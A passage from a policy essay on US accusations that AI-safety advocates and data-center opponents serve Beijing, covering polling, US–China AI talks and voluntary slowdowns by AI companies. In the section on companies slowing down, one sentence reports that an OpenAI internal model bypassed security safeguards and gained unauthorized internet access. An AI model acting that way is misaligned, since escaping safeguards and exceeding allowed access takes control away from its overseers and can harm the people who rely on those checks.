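Conservatives who worry about China disagree about whether the accusation is wise. Rosen suspected Beijing of working through Sanders, but Ryan Fedasiuk, also a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, warned on X that it was "not a winning political message" to tell Americans who dislike AI that the Chinese Communist Party had paid for their opinions, Domino Theory reported. His warning was about tactics and did not address whether any of the accusation was true.

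In the May paper *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) described the panel as part of a Chinese diplomatic effort. A week after the panel, a Chinese vice minister spoke at the United Nations about China's role in shaping global rules for AI. Wong and Fedasiuk argue that countries are still deciding on those rules and that the country that sets them gives its companies an advantage abroad. Chinese companies offer cheap models that anyone can download, which could help spread Chinese standards. American companies would then face higher costs and political dilemmas in markets where Beijing's approach had become normal.

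This objection to the panel is better than most of those in the newspapers because it doesn't depend on Xue and Zeng having secret instructions. They openly take part in Beijing's work on AI governance. But the objection concerns international standards and gives little reason to suspect American opponents of data centers. It may even be a reason for more contact with Chinese experts, because the United States can't influence rules it refuses to discuss.

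Domino Theory also cites a poll by Gregory Ferenstein and researchers at Stanford and Berkeley. About 30 percent of Democrats and roughly half of Republicans thought America should accelerate AI innovation as quickly as possible, compared with 77 percent of technology company founders. The question doesn't measure whether people believe the accusation about China or whether hearing it changes their minds. But about half of Republicans did not take the industry's side, which suggests why Fedasiuk was worried.

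Opponents of data centers won nearly everywhere in November's local votes after months of claims about China, which fits Fedasiuk's warning, but many of those voters may never have heard the claims. Researchers could properly test the accusation's effect by showing it to a random half of a group of voters and then asking everyone in the group about AI regulation and data centers.

Max Tegmark thinks concern about AI is spreading across the political spectrum. At the panel he joked about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", a reference to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and a fierce critic of the Chinese Communist Party. Tegmark also said that allowing chatbots that may harm young people because of China "makes absolutely no sense", Axios reported. He has an interest in making the coalition sound broad, but Josh Hawley's support for a national moratorium shows that it extends beyond the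 left. It would be hard to portray either Hawley or Bannon as a friend of Beijing.

Democrats are divided too. John Fetterman of Pennsylvania and Mark Warner opposed the moratorium. In this dispute, a politician's party does not reliably predict their views on data centers, China or AI safety.

### Trump's talks with Xi

Within days of Bessent's attack on the panel, the Wall Street Journal reported that the US and Chinese governments were considering official talks about AI, which Bessent would lead, according to Transformer. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office welcomed the news in its May 11 statement, and Bessent discussed guardrails at the summit that followed.

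The talks became more formal in the fall. After another summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026).

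Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. The results were far from the treaty Sanders wanted.

The fall talks further weakened the charge that discussing AI safety with China serves Beijing. A critic can still answer that a panel, unlike a president, doesn't bargain with China, but the objection is then about bargaining rather than loyalty.

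Talks between presidents do not answer the objections to Sanders's one-sided moratorium. Wong and Fedasiuk's concern about standards also remains until the governments say what the joint guardrails are. If the guardrails followed Chinese rules that American companies found costly to meet, the talks could help Beijing even if Trump had bargained firmly.

The talks did not end the accusations. Cotton sent his letter weeks after the Beijing summit, and Trump attacked "traitors" in the same month the two governments announced their dialogue. Gooden's July letter left out the panel, but by then critics had a better subject in the fake accounts OpenAI had discovered.

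### When AI companies slowed themselves down

In September, Amodei published an essay calling for the AI industry to slow down. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. This reaction is rough evidence of what Beijing wants, since Chinese officials might have welcomed the essay if China were mainly trying to slow American AI.

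The test is imperfect because Amodei also wanted Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad. Beijing had good reason to dislike these measures whatever it thought about a slowdown. Xiang Ligang, one of three researchers whom Global Times interviewed, complained that Amodei was trying to hold China back while admitting that a slowdown would eventually need its cooperation. Another, Xiao Qian, who works at the Tsinghua institute that Xue runs, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

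American companies then slowed some of their own AI development. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would wait until at least January to begin pretraining, the first major stage of building its next model. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. After training each model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it to improve later models.

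These delays should look suspicious by Muse's standard of "convergence of interest", because they give Chinese companies time to catch up, and both American companies acknowledged that slowing down has competitive disadvantages. Yet Lotz's account from the day of the announcement doesn't mention anyone accusing Anthropic of serving China, though critics may have made the charge later. Sacks had come closest in August, when he warned that the regulation Amodei favored would handicap the United States, but he was making the competition argument.

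Critics have good reasons to treat Anthropic's delay differently from a moratorium. It is voluntary and short, and the company can reverse it, while Sanders's bill would bind the whole industry until Congress acted. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Amodei's reputation for toughness on China probably also protects him. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But his stance doesn't change how much time a delay gives Chinese developers, so it shouldn't matter to a critic who judges a delay by who benefits from it.

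Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is an even more awkward case for the accusers. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, he and Sam Altman, the chief executive, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Brockman is also a major donor to Leading the Future, the super PAC tied to Leamer's group. Leamer had written in May that America's AI doomers were doing Beijing's work.
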